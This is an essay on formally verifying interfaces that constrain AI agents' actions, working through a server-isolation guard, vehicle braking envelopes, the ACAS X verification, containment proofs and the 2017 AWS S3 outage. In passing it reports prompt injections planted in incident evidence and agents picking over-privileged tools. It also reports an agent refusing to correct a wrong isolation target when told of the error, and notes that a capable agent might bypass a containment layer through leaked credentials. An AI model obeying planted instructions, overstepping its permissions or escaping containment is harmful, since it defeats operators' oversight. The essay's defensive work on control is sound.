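| Call | Most servers offline at once if accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| isolate(3, 60, 30) | 3 | accept |
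| isolate(3, 70, 30) | 6 | reject |
| isolate(1, 70, 30) | 4 | accept |
| isolate(3, 95, 40) | 4 | accept |
| isolate(1, 110, 20) | 5 | reject |

If there are no earlier bookings, the guard rejects all 3,570 unsafe settings and no others on the first call.

Variables can also replace the numbers 10, 6 and 4. If a group has N servers and M of them must keep serving, the guard compares the sum with N − M, and the same proof works as long as maintenance alone never takes out more than N − M servers. The proof covers a group of 8,000 as well as a group of 10, without a cutoff. It also covers the rule that at least 60% of hosts must serve, with N − M equal to 0.4N rounded down.

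Like the cutoff results, the proof assumes that checking and booking happen as one indivisible action. It also assumes that a server is offline only while it is booked out. This second assumption fails if a server doesn't rejoin on time or if another tool takes servers offline without booking them.

### A vehicle that must stop in time

Bookings change in whole steps, but speeds, temperatures and network loads change continuously. An invariant for a continuous system has to hold at every moment. The usual example is a vehicle approaching a point it must not pass.

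Let v be the vehicle's speed, D the distance that remains, and b the rate at which full braking slows it down, which is the braking force divided by the vehicle's mass. Braking to a standstill takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the vehicle covers v²/(2b). It can stop in time if this is at most D, or

v² ≤ 2bD.

With b = 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 160 metres from twice that speed.

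To show that braking preserves this condition, consider the quantity h = v² − 2bD. During full braking, v falls at the rate b and D falls at the rate v, so h changes at the rate

2v × (−b) − 2b × (−v) = 0.

So if h is zero or negative when braking starts, it stays zero or negative. Beyond the stopping point, D is negative, which would make h positive, so the vehicle never passes that point. This one calculation holds for every speed, distance and braking force, without solving the equations of motion.

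The function h is a barrier certificate, which means it is at most zero in every starting state, positive in every bad state, and never increases as the system moves. Because h contains the braking force b as a symbol, it gives one certificate for each braking force. Mallik and Žikelić search for functions that play the same role in systems that move at random.

A controller also needs to know when it may speed up. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a train that can either accelerate at a rate A or brake at a rate b, with at most T seconds between decisions. Accelerating is safe if the train can still stop after doing it for T seconds:

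D ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

The terms vT + AT²/2 give the distance covered while accelerating, and the last term is the stopping distance from the higher speed. With v = 20, A = 2, b = 5 and T = 1, the train needs 69.4 metres. It covers 21 metres in the next second, reaching 22 metres per second, and then needs the remaining 48.4 metres to stop.

The train may always brake, and it may accelerate if the inequality holds. These two rules form a control envelope. They don't restrict anything else, such as comfort, punctuality or energy use. A program can choose any action the envelope allows, even if nobody understands how it chooses. A later section explains how shields enforce such envelopes at run time.

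### States from which safety remains possible

Accelerating for long enough breaks the condition v² ≤ 2bD, but while it holds, the driver can always preserve it by braking. A set of states with this property is called a controlled invariant set. As Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, from any state in the set, some action is always available that keeps the system inside it indefinitely.

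Repeated shrinking finds the largest such set. It starts with all the states that satisfy the safety property, removes every state from which no action is sure to keep the system in the set, and repeats until nothing is left to remove. For isolate with k = 4 and no way to cancel a call, the first pass removes the states at minute 119 in which the isolation still has at least two minutes to run, because it would continue into the maintenance period. The second removes those at minute 118 with at least three minutes to run. The process stops after 59 passes, when it has removed isolate(4, 61, 60). Among the isolations that begin before maintenance, the ones that remain are those that end by minute 120, which is again the condition s + d ≤ 120.

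If the template had a cancel command that restored the servers immediately, the first pass would remove no states, since the controller could cancel at minute 119. Adding a fallback can make many more states acceptable, as long as it always works.

Shrinking can go on forever when there are infinitely many states. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment decides how long the controller must wait before picking again. The largest possible envelope consists of the states from which the controller can stay safe forever, but a program can't work through infinitely many rounds. CESAR therefore restricts the controller to a single action, repeated forever. For the train that action is braking, and the game reduces to a formula for the stopping distance. CESAR then works out the condition under which the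 train may accelerate, with the speed, the braking rate and the other quantities left as symbols.

Any state that is safe under this restriction is also safe without it, because extra options can't hurt the controller. The restriction could exclude some safe states, so the program also tries to prove that it excludes none. It succeeds for the train, because accelerating won't help if braking can't stop the train in time. CESAR depends on a procedure for simplifying arithmetic formulas whose running time can grow doubly exponentially. In one benchmark, simplifying at intermediate stages cut the time from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

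Many systems have no convenient formula for their motion, so engineers compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after a given time. The exact set often has an awkward shape, so programs compute a larger, simpler one that contains it. For example, a train travelling at 20 metres per second, which can accelerate at up to 2 or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, will after one second have covered 17.5 to 21 metres and be moving at 15 to 22 metres per second. A box with these limits includes some impossible states, such as having covered 21 metres but slowed to 15 metres per second. The train is safe if the box contains no bad state, but the result is inconclusive if it does contain one.

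A reachable-set calculation covers only a limited time, but Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, prove that one period between control decisions can be enough. The engineer picks a set of states and an envelope of allowed commands, and checks three things:

- After one period, the system is back in the set.
- During the period, it never enters a bad state.
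- The envelope contains only commands that the machine can carry out.

By induction, the system then stays safe forever. The software that computes the sets could still be wrong, because it rounds numbers and nobody has proved it correct. Hellwig and colleagues therefore use it only to propose an answer, which they check with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Proving from scratch that one many-sided shape lies inside another can take too long, so the software also supplies a list of numbers that makes the containment easy to confirm.

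### Checking an aircraft system against proved safe regions

These methods have also helped find faults in ACAS X, an industrial system for avoiding aircraft collisions that engineers also stress-tested with directed searches. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course. It chooses its advice from a huge table of scores, which a computer optimized to make near-collisions unlikely while disturbing pilots as little as possible. A near-collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

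In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first worked out, without looking at the table, when each piece of advice is safe. Suppose the system tells a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Their model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, then keeps climbing at least that fast. The slowest response that complies traces a curve followed by a straight line, and every other permitted flight path lies above it. So the advice is safe if the other aircraft stays far enough below or to the side of the slowest path.

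That argument gives a formula that refers to every future moment. This form suits a proof, and the team verified it in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, with the speeds, distances and accelerations as symbols. But evaluating it for hundreds of billions of situations would take too long, so the team wrote a second formula that describes the edge of the safe region directly and proved the two equivalent. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) say in a longer account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, that they first tried to prove the second formula safe on its own, which was much harder. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same pair of formulas to show how a proof can carry over from one version of a model to another.

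The team then compared the table's advice with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 points of its grid. A point counted as a counterexample if the table's advice lay outside its safe region while some other advice would have been provably safe. The results depended little on how quickly the pilot reacted:

| Assumed pilot reaction | Counterexamples | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 15,160,434,734 | 2.3% |
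| Immediate | 15,639,730,729 | 2.4% |

The other 97.7% and 97.6% were not all safe, because they include points at which no available advice was provably safe.

One counterexample shows how the system's advice could create a danger. Two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The one with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the other is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither pilot does anything, the first aircraft passes about 560 feet above the second. But ACAS X advises against climbing. If the pilot levels off immediately and gets no further advice, the aircraft pass about 30 feet apart vertically. The ACAS X developers had also found this behaviour in simulations and were fixing it in a later version.

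Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were less serious. The safe regions required each piece of advice to remain safe even if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. The developers regarded many of these cases as false alarms. In 2016, Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a second kind of region, in which advice is acceptable if later advice can still correct it. This reduced the counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In each remaining case, the system might no longer be able to correct its advice, although a different choice would have been provably safe.

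The comparison covered 16 combinations of delays and accelerations. Because these quantities were variables in the proof, the team could insert new values without redoing it. Checking all 16 combinations took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The proof had taken hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which describes a way to generate the explicit safe regions automatically.

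The proof covers the safe regions, but the comparison with the table is only a very thorough test. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points, and good advice at neighbouring points doesn't guarantee good advice between them. The model also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) instead treats the intruder as an independent player whose manoeuvres may make matters worse. *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, by Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, provided the verified safety condition used to evaluate the final version of ACAS X.

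The same approach would suit an AI that picks response settings in a way nobody can analyse. A team could prove a safe region for the template once and then check the AI's choices against it, even after retraining.

### Finding the invariant automatically

Checking an invariant is often routine, but finding one can take experts weeks or months. Ang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a protocol that elects a leader among computers arranged in a ring. Each computer sends its identification number to its neighbour. A computer passes on any number larger than its own and discards any smaller one. A computer that gets its own number back becomes the leader.

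There can be only one leader because only the largest number makes it all the way round. Proving this with an invariant is harder, because the invariant must still hold after a step from any state that satisfies it, including states the protocol can never reach. Suppose an engineer tries the condition that any leader, and any computer that has received its own number back, has the largest number. This condition allows a state in which a small number is about to arrive back at its sender, and the next step breaks it. Ruling out that state exposes a similar one a step earlier. The condition that finally works is that every number in transit has passed only computers with smaller numbers.

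Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, automated this search in a program called IC3Syn. It builds on IC3, an older method that keeps a series of conditions, the first for the starting states and each later one for states that the protocol can reach in one more step. The program repeats the following steps:

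1. It looks for a state that satisfies the latest condition but from which one step violates the safety property.
2. It searches backwards to find out whether an earlier condition allows any way into that state. If the trail leads back to a starting state, the protocol is unsafe.
3. If there is no way in, it asks a language model for additional conditions that would exclude the state.
4. It uses model checkers to test each suggestion and keeps only those that pass.

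When two neighbouring conditions in the series become identical, no step leads out of the states they describe, so the program has a candidate invariant. A bad suggestion from the language model wastes time but can't make a false invariant pass the checks. If none of the language model's suggestions help, the program can exclude the troublesome states directly.

With Claude Opus 4.6, IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test set. When the researchers instead asked the model to write complete invariants and gave it feedback on every failure, it solved 23. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash solved 27 with IC3Syn. The structure of the search therefore mattered more than the choice of model in this experiment, though newer models may need less help.

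In two-phase commit, a coordinator asks a group of computers to vote on a transaction. It tells them to commit if all vote yes, and to abort if one votes no or fails. The safety property requires, among other things, that no computer aborts unless a flag records that something went wrong. Prompted directly, the language model made 44 attempts within the ten-minute limit, and none succeeded. Many of its conditions were correct, but it kept adding one that said the coordinator sends an abort signal only if at least one computer didn't vote yes. This was too strong, because a computer can vote yes and then crash. The failed checks didn't show which of the 13 to 26 conditions was wrong, so the model kept switching between similar versions.

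IC3Syn gave the model one state to exclude, in which a single computer had received an abort signal although the flag was not set. The model suggested, among other things, that abort signals go either to every computer or to none, and that condition passed. IC3Syn needed only two calls to the model and finished in 171 seconds. IC3PO, an older tool that doesn't use a language model, solved the same protocol in two seconds and solved 26 of the 29 protocols. However, it accepts only a more restricted way of describing protocols, and it failed on the three hardest. One of those, from the database MongoDB, took IC3Syn about 75 minutes.

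IC3Syn checks its invariants only for small, fixed groups of computers, so they could still fail in larger groups. Cao and colleagues therefore used TLAPS, a proof checker, to prove that all 29 invariants hold for groups of any size. AI agents wrote most of these proofs with little human help. The proof for the MongoDB protocol has more than 3,000 lines, none of which a person wrote directly.

Ang and colleagues propose a method that avoids searching for an invariant, and they have applied it to six protocols. The user describes a set of typical runs and proves that every possible run is equivalent to one of them, apart from the order of steps that don't affect one another. The user then has to prove safety only for the typical runs, and can reuse the proof that they cover all the others for other safety properties. In the ring, it is enough to follow one number at a time.

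### Making an envelope less conservative

An envelope guarantees that everything inside it is safe, but it may leave out many other safe cases. Engineers call such an envelope conservative. The capacity guard is conservative when calls overlap, because it counts servers without recording which ones. If two overlapping calls both isolate servers 1, 2 and 3, the guard counts six and rejects the second call, although only three would be offline.

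Booking specific servers and counting each one once per minute fixes this. The proof stays almost the same, except that B(t) is now the number of different servers booked out at minute t. But a more precise envelope often needs more information, and here the caller has to name the servers, while the current template takes only the number to isolate.

Sometimes an envelope is too small because the proof considers only a simple fallback. Kabra and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves at a constant speed, only left or down, in a corridor with a bend. If it must keep to one direction forever, only the vertical part of the corridor is safe, because a robot in the horizontal part eventually hits a wall. Allowing one change of direction adds most of the horizontal part, provided that the robot can't cross the corridor's width between two decisions. Allowing more changes adds nothing.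 The program also proved that the part still excluded, a dead end, is unsafe, so the envelope can't be made larger.

Uncertainty about the system is another common reason. Feng and colleagues consider a train whose brakes may be weaker than expected, so that the actual acceleration is θ times the commanded one plus an unknown amount φ. The controller has to assume the smallest possible θ and the largest possible φ. If full braking should slow the train by 5 metres per second squared, but θ could be as low as 0.8 and φ as high as 0.5, the guaranteed deceleration is only 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 = 3.5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the controller must then allow 57 metres to stop, instead of the 40 needed with full braking. If measurements during the journey show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ at most 0.15, the distance falls to 43.5 metres.

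These limits appear in the safety proof as symbols rather than fixed numbers, so the proof remains valid when the controller updates them. Feng and colleagues also require that tighter limits can only enlarge the envelope. Otherwise, an update could mean that the train's current state no longer counts as safe. Because the measurements are noisy, both the limits and the safety guarantee hold only with a certain probability.

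Hashimoto and colleagues assume even less and estimate from data how the system responds to each action. Their program computes an envelope of states from which the system can stay safe for a chosen number of steps with a chosen probability. It is designed to underestimate the chance of staying safe, so the envelope starts small and can grow as data accumulate. The statistical guarantee applies to a set fixed in advance. If the program uses the same data to find a set and to verify it, as the version that updates itself during operation does, the guarantee does not automatically hold and the set needs a separate check.

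## What changes when an AI chooses the values?

The proof of the booking guard holds no matter who calls the template. A failure rate measured in tests does not carry over from one caller to another, because it depends on how the settings were chosen.

### Sampled settings and selected settings

Let q(p) be the probability that a caller picks setting p. The caller's failure rate is then

the sum of q(p) over all unsafe settings p.

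With random sampling, every q(p) is 1/57,600 and the sum is 6.2%. The failure rate is 0% for a caller that never isolates more than three servers and 100% for one that always picks isolate(4, 90, 60). The agent in the first section, which always isolates four servers for 60 minutes, fails 37% of the time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) likewise treats a failure rate as a property of a program together with a known or estimated distribution of inputs.

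A team could try to correct for the agent's preferences, but here that would take more random tests than there are settings. If the agent is never more than c times as likely as a random sampler to pick a setting, its failure rate is at most c times the unsafe share. This agent uses only 240 of the 57,600 settings, so c is 240. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1%, the team would have to show that the unsafe share is below 1%/240, or about 0.004%. By the rule of three, that takes about 72,000 clean random tests. After 300 clean tests, up to 576 settings could still be unsafe, including all 240 that the agent uses.

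The team could also test the agent instead of the template, on 300 simulated incidents. If the agent never violates the safety property, the team can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1% of such incidents. The result no longer applies once the vendor updates the model, somebody edits the prompt, or an attacker learns when to set off the alarm.

### What agents tend to choose

Language models don't pick numbers uniformly, even when asked to. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of cases. With 42 excluded, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. A team that wants random test settings should therefore use a random number generator.

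These habits do not always make failures more likely. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruction-tuned models that choose arbitrarily almost never pick the smallest or largest number available. An agent with that habit might never isolate four servers (k = 4), and so never break the safety property. But if it did isolate four, and always for 42 minutes, it would fail at 71 of the 240 start minutes, or 30%.

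During an incident, an agent has reasons to prefer some values to others. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks with six tools each. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three had more power than it needed. Three of the models chose an overpowered tool too early in fewer than 10% of tasks, while the worst model did so in 65%. Failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose an overpowered tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

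Two of the five kinds of excess in the study resemble the parameters k and d. Tools with excessive scope affected more than the task required, and tools with excessive persistence had effects that lasted longer than necessary. All eleven models chose excessive persistence more often than excessive scope. GPT-5.2's rates were 16.5% for persistence and 2.0% for scope. The models were choosing between named tools, so this is only indirect evidence of how they would set a number, but it suggests that durations need at least as much attention as server counts.

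*FORTIS* (2026) reports that models also prefer tools with fewer required arguments, even when they have the information to fill in the rest. An agent with that preference might leave out an optional duration, and an OpenC2 isolation without a duration never expires.

Attackers can also influence which values the AI chooses. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models respond to simulated incidents in which some of the evidence contained planted instructions. Crude instructions rarely worked, but instructions written to fit the incident worked in 15 to 25% of episodes. An instruction counted as working if the model issued a command containing a detail, such as a host name, that appeared only in the planted text.

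Filters catch many such attacks. Koutidis and colleagues put a filter in front of their model and raised the share of malicious inputs detected from 25% to 94.5%. However, 11 of 200 still got through, and a real attacker can keep trying. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

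### Treating the AI's output as arbitrary

Verification languages have a standard command for expressing that assumption, usually called "havoc". It gives a variable an arbitrary value of its type, and the proof must hold for every such value. With havoc, the verifier treats the AI as a procedure that can return any action the interface accepts, at any time and in any order.

For isolate, the AI may return any of the 57,600 settings. Without a guard, the proof fails, and isolate(4, 90, 31) is one counterexample. With the booking guard, the proof succeeds because it doesn't depend on any facts about the caller. In the timed games described earlier, a controller had to succeed whatever its environment did. Under havoc semantics, the AI is part of the environment, so the guard has to maintain safety whichever settings the AI returns.

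This affects how designers should handle durations. If isolate kept servers offline until the AI sent a separate "restore" command, nobody could prove that the servers would come back, because an arbitrary caller might never send it. Instead, the action that starts the isolation also sets it to end within 60 minutes, so the servers' return doesn't depend on another decision by the AI.

### The containment theorem

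In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) develop this idea into a general method. They verify the containment layer, the software that turns a model's output into effects on the outside world. They represent the AI in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, as a procedure with no body. The verifier can use only the procedure's return type, Action, which lists the actions the layer offers and the arguments each takes.

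The proof compares an abstract model of the layer, which contains the safety rule in a simple form, with an implementation model, which describes in more detail how the software works. In each step, both models receive the same action a from the AI, and the system moves from state s to state s′ and emits an event e, such as an accepted isolation. If the layer rejects the action, the event has no effect. The safety rule is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on all four, and each model has its own version.

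The implementation refines the abstract model if three conditions hold:

- The two starting states correspond.
- If two states correspond and the implementation takes a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same action and a corresponding event, and the resulting states correspond too.
- If the abstract step satisfies its version of the rule, the implementation step satisfies its own version.

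The theorem assumes that the abstract model satisfies its rule for every possible sequence of actions and that the implementation refines the abstract model. It follows that the implementation satisfies its rule at every step, whichever AI supplies the actions.

Whatever sequence of actions an AI produces, we can feed the same sequence to the abstract model. By the first condition, the two systems start in corresponding states, and by the second, they stay in corresponding states. The abstract model never breaks its rule, so by the third condition the implementation doesn't either. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's training, goals or abilities.

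To see what refinement adds, suppose the abstract model of isolate stores the number of booked servers, B(t), for each minute t, while the software stores a list of accepted calls. The two states correspond if every B(t) equals the sum of k over the listed calls that cover minute t. They correspond at the start, when the list is empty and every B(t) is zero. When the AI requests isolate(3, 60, 30), the software adds the call to its list and the model adds 3 to B(t) from minute 60 up to minute 90, so the states still correspond.

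Suppose a programmer makes the software hold servers through minute s + d instead of releasing them at that minute. After isolate(4, 90, 30), four servers would still be offline at minute 120, when maintenance takes a fifth server offline, but the abstract model would show those four as released. The states would no longer correspond, so Dafny would reject the refinement proof.

The theorem is about events in a model. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney must also assume what they call effect exclusivity, which means that every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the layer's interface and appears in the model as an event.

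### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a small open-source framework for building AI agents. Their interface had four kinds of action. Under the safety rule, an agent could read files only in a chosen folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

Language models wrote the specification, the model of the software and the proof. Moon and Varshney hid the code from the step that wrote the safety rule, so that the specification wouldn't merely describe the existing code. They compared this with a version in which that step could see the code, and ran each version once on an agent that reads files and once on an agent that answers questions using retrieved documents.

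Before the final proof, each specification had to pass three checks:

- Dafny could read it and found no type errors.
- The proof failed when the program removed most of the invariant.
- The proof failed when a language model introduced a plausible mistake.

All four runs passed these checks and produced complete proofs. Dafny verified each path through an agent's workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Generating the material took more effort, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per run. Moon and Varshney then compiled the verified code to Python and fed it a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

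One of the proofs was much weaker than it looked, and all three checks missed the problem. The document agent kept a list of the documents it had read, but the template for the safety rule had a field only for tool calls, not for documents. Without access to the code, the model used the tool-call field to represent documents, which gave a meaningful rule. With access to the code, it left the field empty because documents are not tool calls. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was then vacuously true, meaning that it held only because there were no recorded tool calls.

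### What matters for durations and timing

The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. The PocketFlow model leaves out timing and concurrency, and for a template like isolate, timing is the more important omission. A proof of this kind can show that the layer orders four servers back at minute 120, but not that they return by then. For isolate(4, 90, 30), a one-minute delay breaks the safety property. If servers can return up to five minutes late, another 300 settings become unsafe, bringing the total to 3,870.

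A designer can account for this by having the guard book each server until s + d + δ, where δ is the longest possible delay. The proof remains almost the same, but δ has to come from measurements or from a guarantee about the equipment. To handle concurrent requests, the guard also has to check and book in one indivisible action, which a single queue for all requests ensures.

Effect exclusivity is nearly as important. The guard can't protect the servers if the AI can also log in to a network switch and disconnect them there. Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable agent may be better at violating effect exclusivity, which the theorem assumes, by finding a forgotten password or a flaw in the software beneath the layer. They also recommend sandboxing, in which the operating system restricts what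 the agent's process can reach.

The interface also has to be narrow enough for the verifier to prove a useful rule. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", the verifier must allow for any command and can prove hardly any useful rule. Isolate has just three whole-number parameters with fixed limits, so this matters less. But the proof doesn't cover the code that converts the AI's text into those numbers. If that code let through a duration of 600 minutes, the proof wouldn't cover the result.

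Vacuous rules are dangerous but fairly easy to catch. If the specification of isolate never increased the count of isolated servers, the rule that the count stays at or below four would be trivially true. A team can test for this by using the verifier to search for a reachable state in which the count is above zero. Moon and Varshney propose a similar check for their own method.

### Safe settings can still be bad choices

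An AI can still choose bad values when a proof shows that no setting breaks the safety property. For example, isolate(4, 0, 60) and isolate(4, 60, 60) both pass the booking guard, and together they keep four servers offline for two hours. If there is no attack, the business needlessly loses 480 server-minutes of capacity.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a similar mistake in an incident-response exercise. One agent worked out that the compromised machine was vpn-gw-2, but the agent in charge had isolated vpn-gw-1. The first agent pointed out the error and named the right machine, but the agent in charge refused to change the target, and the final record still listed vpn-gw-1. Both names were valid arguments, so an interface check would have accepted either.

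The four models in Barnes's study identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45 to 82.5% of episodes. They had checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38 to 54% of their containment actions.

Failing to act can also do harm, and an agent that never isolates anything satisfies every safety property in this example. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares human and automatic responses in a simulation with 73 attack cases over two days. When a human reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 cases, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When the system isolated machines automatically at a confidence of 0.8 or higher, it contained only 17 cases, but the median time fell to 8.9 minutes. The system took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer working on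 an incident. Raising the threshold to 0.95 still left 1.3 wrongful actions a day.

Designers can turn some bad choices into violations of a safety property. A guard could limit isolation to 600 server-minutes a day, and proving that limit would take another short invariant. But whether a machine should be isolated depends on what is happening on it, which the guard can't observe.

### Should the proof be enough?

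The main argument for ignoring the AI's motives is that nobody can verify them. Tests of a model's behaviour apply only to the situations tested, and Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which hidden behaviour survived safety training. A proof about the interface remains valid after the next model update, and it covers honest mistakes, planted instructions and deliberate sabotage. Similarly, a boiler's pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise.

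The argument for also examining the AI's judgement is that a template is useful only if its permitted range includes some harmful choices. For example, a template that can disconnect a server to stop an attack can also disconnect a healthy server.

I​n my view these arguments support each other, because each kind of evidence supplies something the other lacks.

 *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that sampling can't limit the expected cost of unseen failures if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited harm. A proof about the interface removes the unlimited harm, at least for the effects it covers. The remaining cost then has a simple bound:

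expected harm ≤ number of wrongful actions × greatest harm per action.

One call to isolate can cause a loss of at most 4 × 60 = 240 server-minutes. If an agent made two wrongful calls a day, as in the simulation, the loss would be at most 480 server-minutes a day. The limit per call holds for any agent because the template sets it, but the rate of wrongful calls comes from testing one system and could rise sharply under attack. A team should therefore also decide whether it could tolerate the worst sequence of calls that the guard allows.

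Better judgement reduces wrongful actions, and simple measures can help. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 tasks of Yang and colleagues on eight models. They labelled each tool with its level of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10, which cut premature use of overpowered tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without an overpowered tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. An interface for isolate could show how many server-minutes each setting would use.

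*SafeCommit* (2026) proposes a stricter test: an agent may act only if the action would be safe in every situation in a plausible set. Otherwise, it must gather more evidence or choose a cautious option. Before isolating a server, for instance, the agent would have to consider that the suspicious login might have come from an engineer. The guarantee fails if the set omits the real situation, so the test complements a proof about the interface but can't replace it.

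### Verifying each program or the interface once

Modern agents often write a new plan or program for each task. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that such plans don't exist until the agent receives its goal, although the agent's permissions and available actions set limits beforehand. A team can therefore verify those limits in advance or each plan as it appears.

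In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a request in ordinary language into a small checking program and a list of conditions the program must meet. A verifier called Nagini then proves that the program meets those conditions. While the agent is running, the program checks each action before it takes effect.

In a benchmark of attacks on agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks from 51.9% to zero, and the agents completed 63.3% of their tasks. Asking a language model to judge each action also stopped every attack, but only 40.2% of tasks succeeded. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the success rate of attacks reached zero before they added the formal proof, so the benchmark doesn't show that the proof prevented any attacks. Its benefit would be in cases the benchmark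 doesn't contain.

VeriGuard also relies on a language model to read the agent's output and extract the values for the checking program, and the model can extract a wrong number. If the agent requests isolate(4, 90, 60) and the model extracts a duration of 30, the program approves a safe setting while an unsafe one runs. A typed interface avoids this by passing the same three numbers to the guard and to the action.

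Language models are also unreliable at checking. Nguyen found in *VerAct* that having models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly because they got confused about time and made arithmetic errors. Checking whether s + d is at most 120 requires both reasoning about time and arithmetic. When a symbolic checker verified the actions instead, the agents broke no constraints in 28,080 episodes and succeeded in 80.1% of them.

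In *MAGS*, Wu, Roberts and colleagues (2026) verify every generated program separately. Their agents translate a program into Dafny, repair it until the proof succeeds, and convert it back into executable code. They succeeded with all 220 programs: 100 for graphics processors, 100 for the command line and 20 for robot arms. On average, a program took 36 minutes in the first two groups and 68 minutes in the third, and cost about $9 to $10. In the simulation described above, a human analyst contained the median attack in 28.7 minutes, so such a proof would often arrive too late.

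The proofs also varied in value. Eighteen of the 100 command-line programs failed independent security tests, mostly because the formal description of the commands left out some of their effects. All 20 robot programs were safe, but at first none did its job as well as before, because the repair agents had removed movements that were hard to prove safe. After Wu and colleagues added conditions for success, 11 of the 20 worked.

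*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents a way to check each program that takes less effort. A developer writes a library of permitted operations, and the agent may combine them freely in Haskell, a programming language whose types record what effects a program can have. A type check rejects any program that does something else. In the paper's example, an agent can sort and filter bibliography entries freely, but it can write only entries that came from a trusted database. For isolate, the guarded call would be the library's only way to disconnect a server, and an agent could use it inside loops and conditions.

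| Approach | What the proof or check covers | When it happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | The layer that carries out actions | Once per interface | Effects that bypass the layer |
| Miculicich and colleagues | A generated program that checks actions | Once per rule, then a quick check of each action | A language model extracts the values |
| Zhou and colleagues | The type of each generated program | Before each program runs | Mistakes in the library |
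| Wu and colleagues | The stated safety properties of each generated program | For each program, often over half an hour | Effects missing from the specification |

For isolate, it is better to verify the interface once. The booking guard already covers every sequence of calls, so a separate proof for each plan would add nothing to the safety property. Program-level proofs are more useful for properties the guard can't track, such as whether a playbook copies a server's logs before wiping its disk. Waiting an hour for such a proof is reasonable if a team plans to keep the playbook for years.

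## Can the check be made at the moment of action?

On 28 February 2017, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, were investigating why the billing system for its S3 storage service was running slowly. At 9:37 a.m., one of them followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended.

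Some of those servers supported two other parts of S3: the index that records where every object is and the subsystem that allocates space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 in Northern Virginia returned to normal at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its public dashboard because the tool for editing it depended on S3.

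AWS then changed the command so that it removes capacity more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

### A guard that depends on the current state

A fixed limit, such as "at most four servers", looks only at the request. AWS's minimum-capacity rule also looks at the state of the system, since the same request can be harmless one day and disastrous the next. The equivalent guard for isolate(k, s, d) runs at minute s and counts the servers that are serving at that moment. If there are n of them, the isolation may start only if

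n − k ≥ 6.

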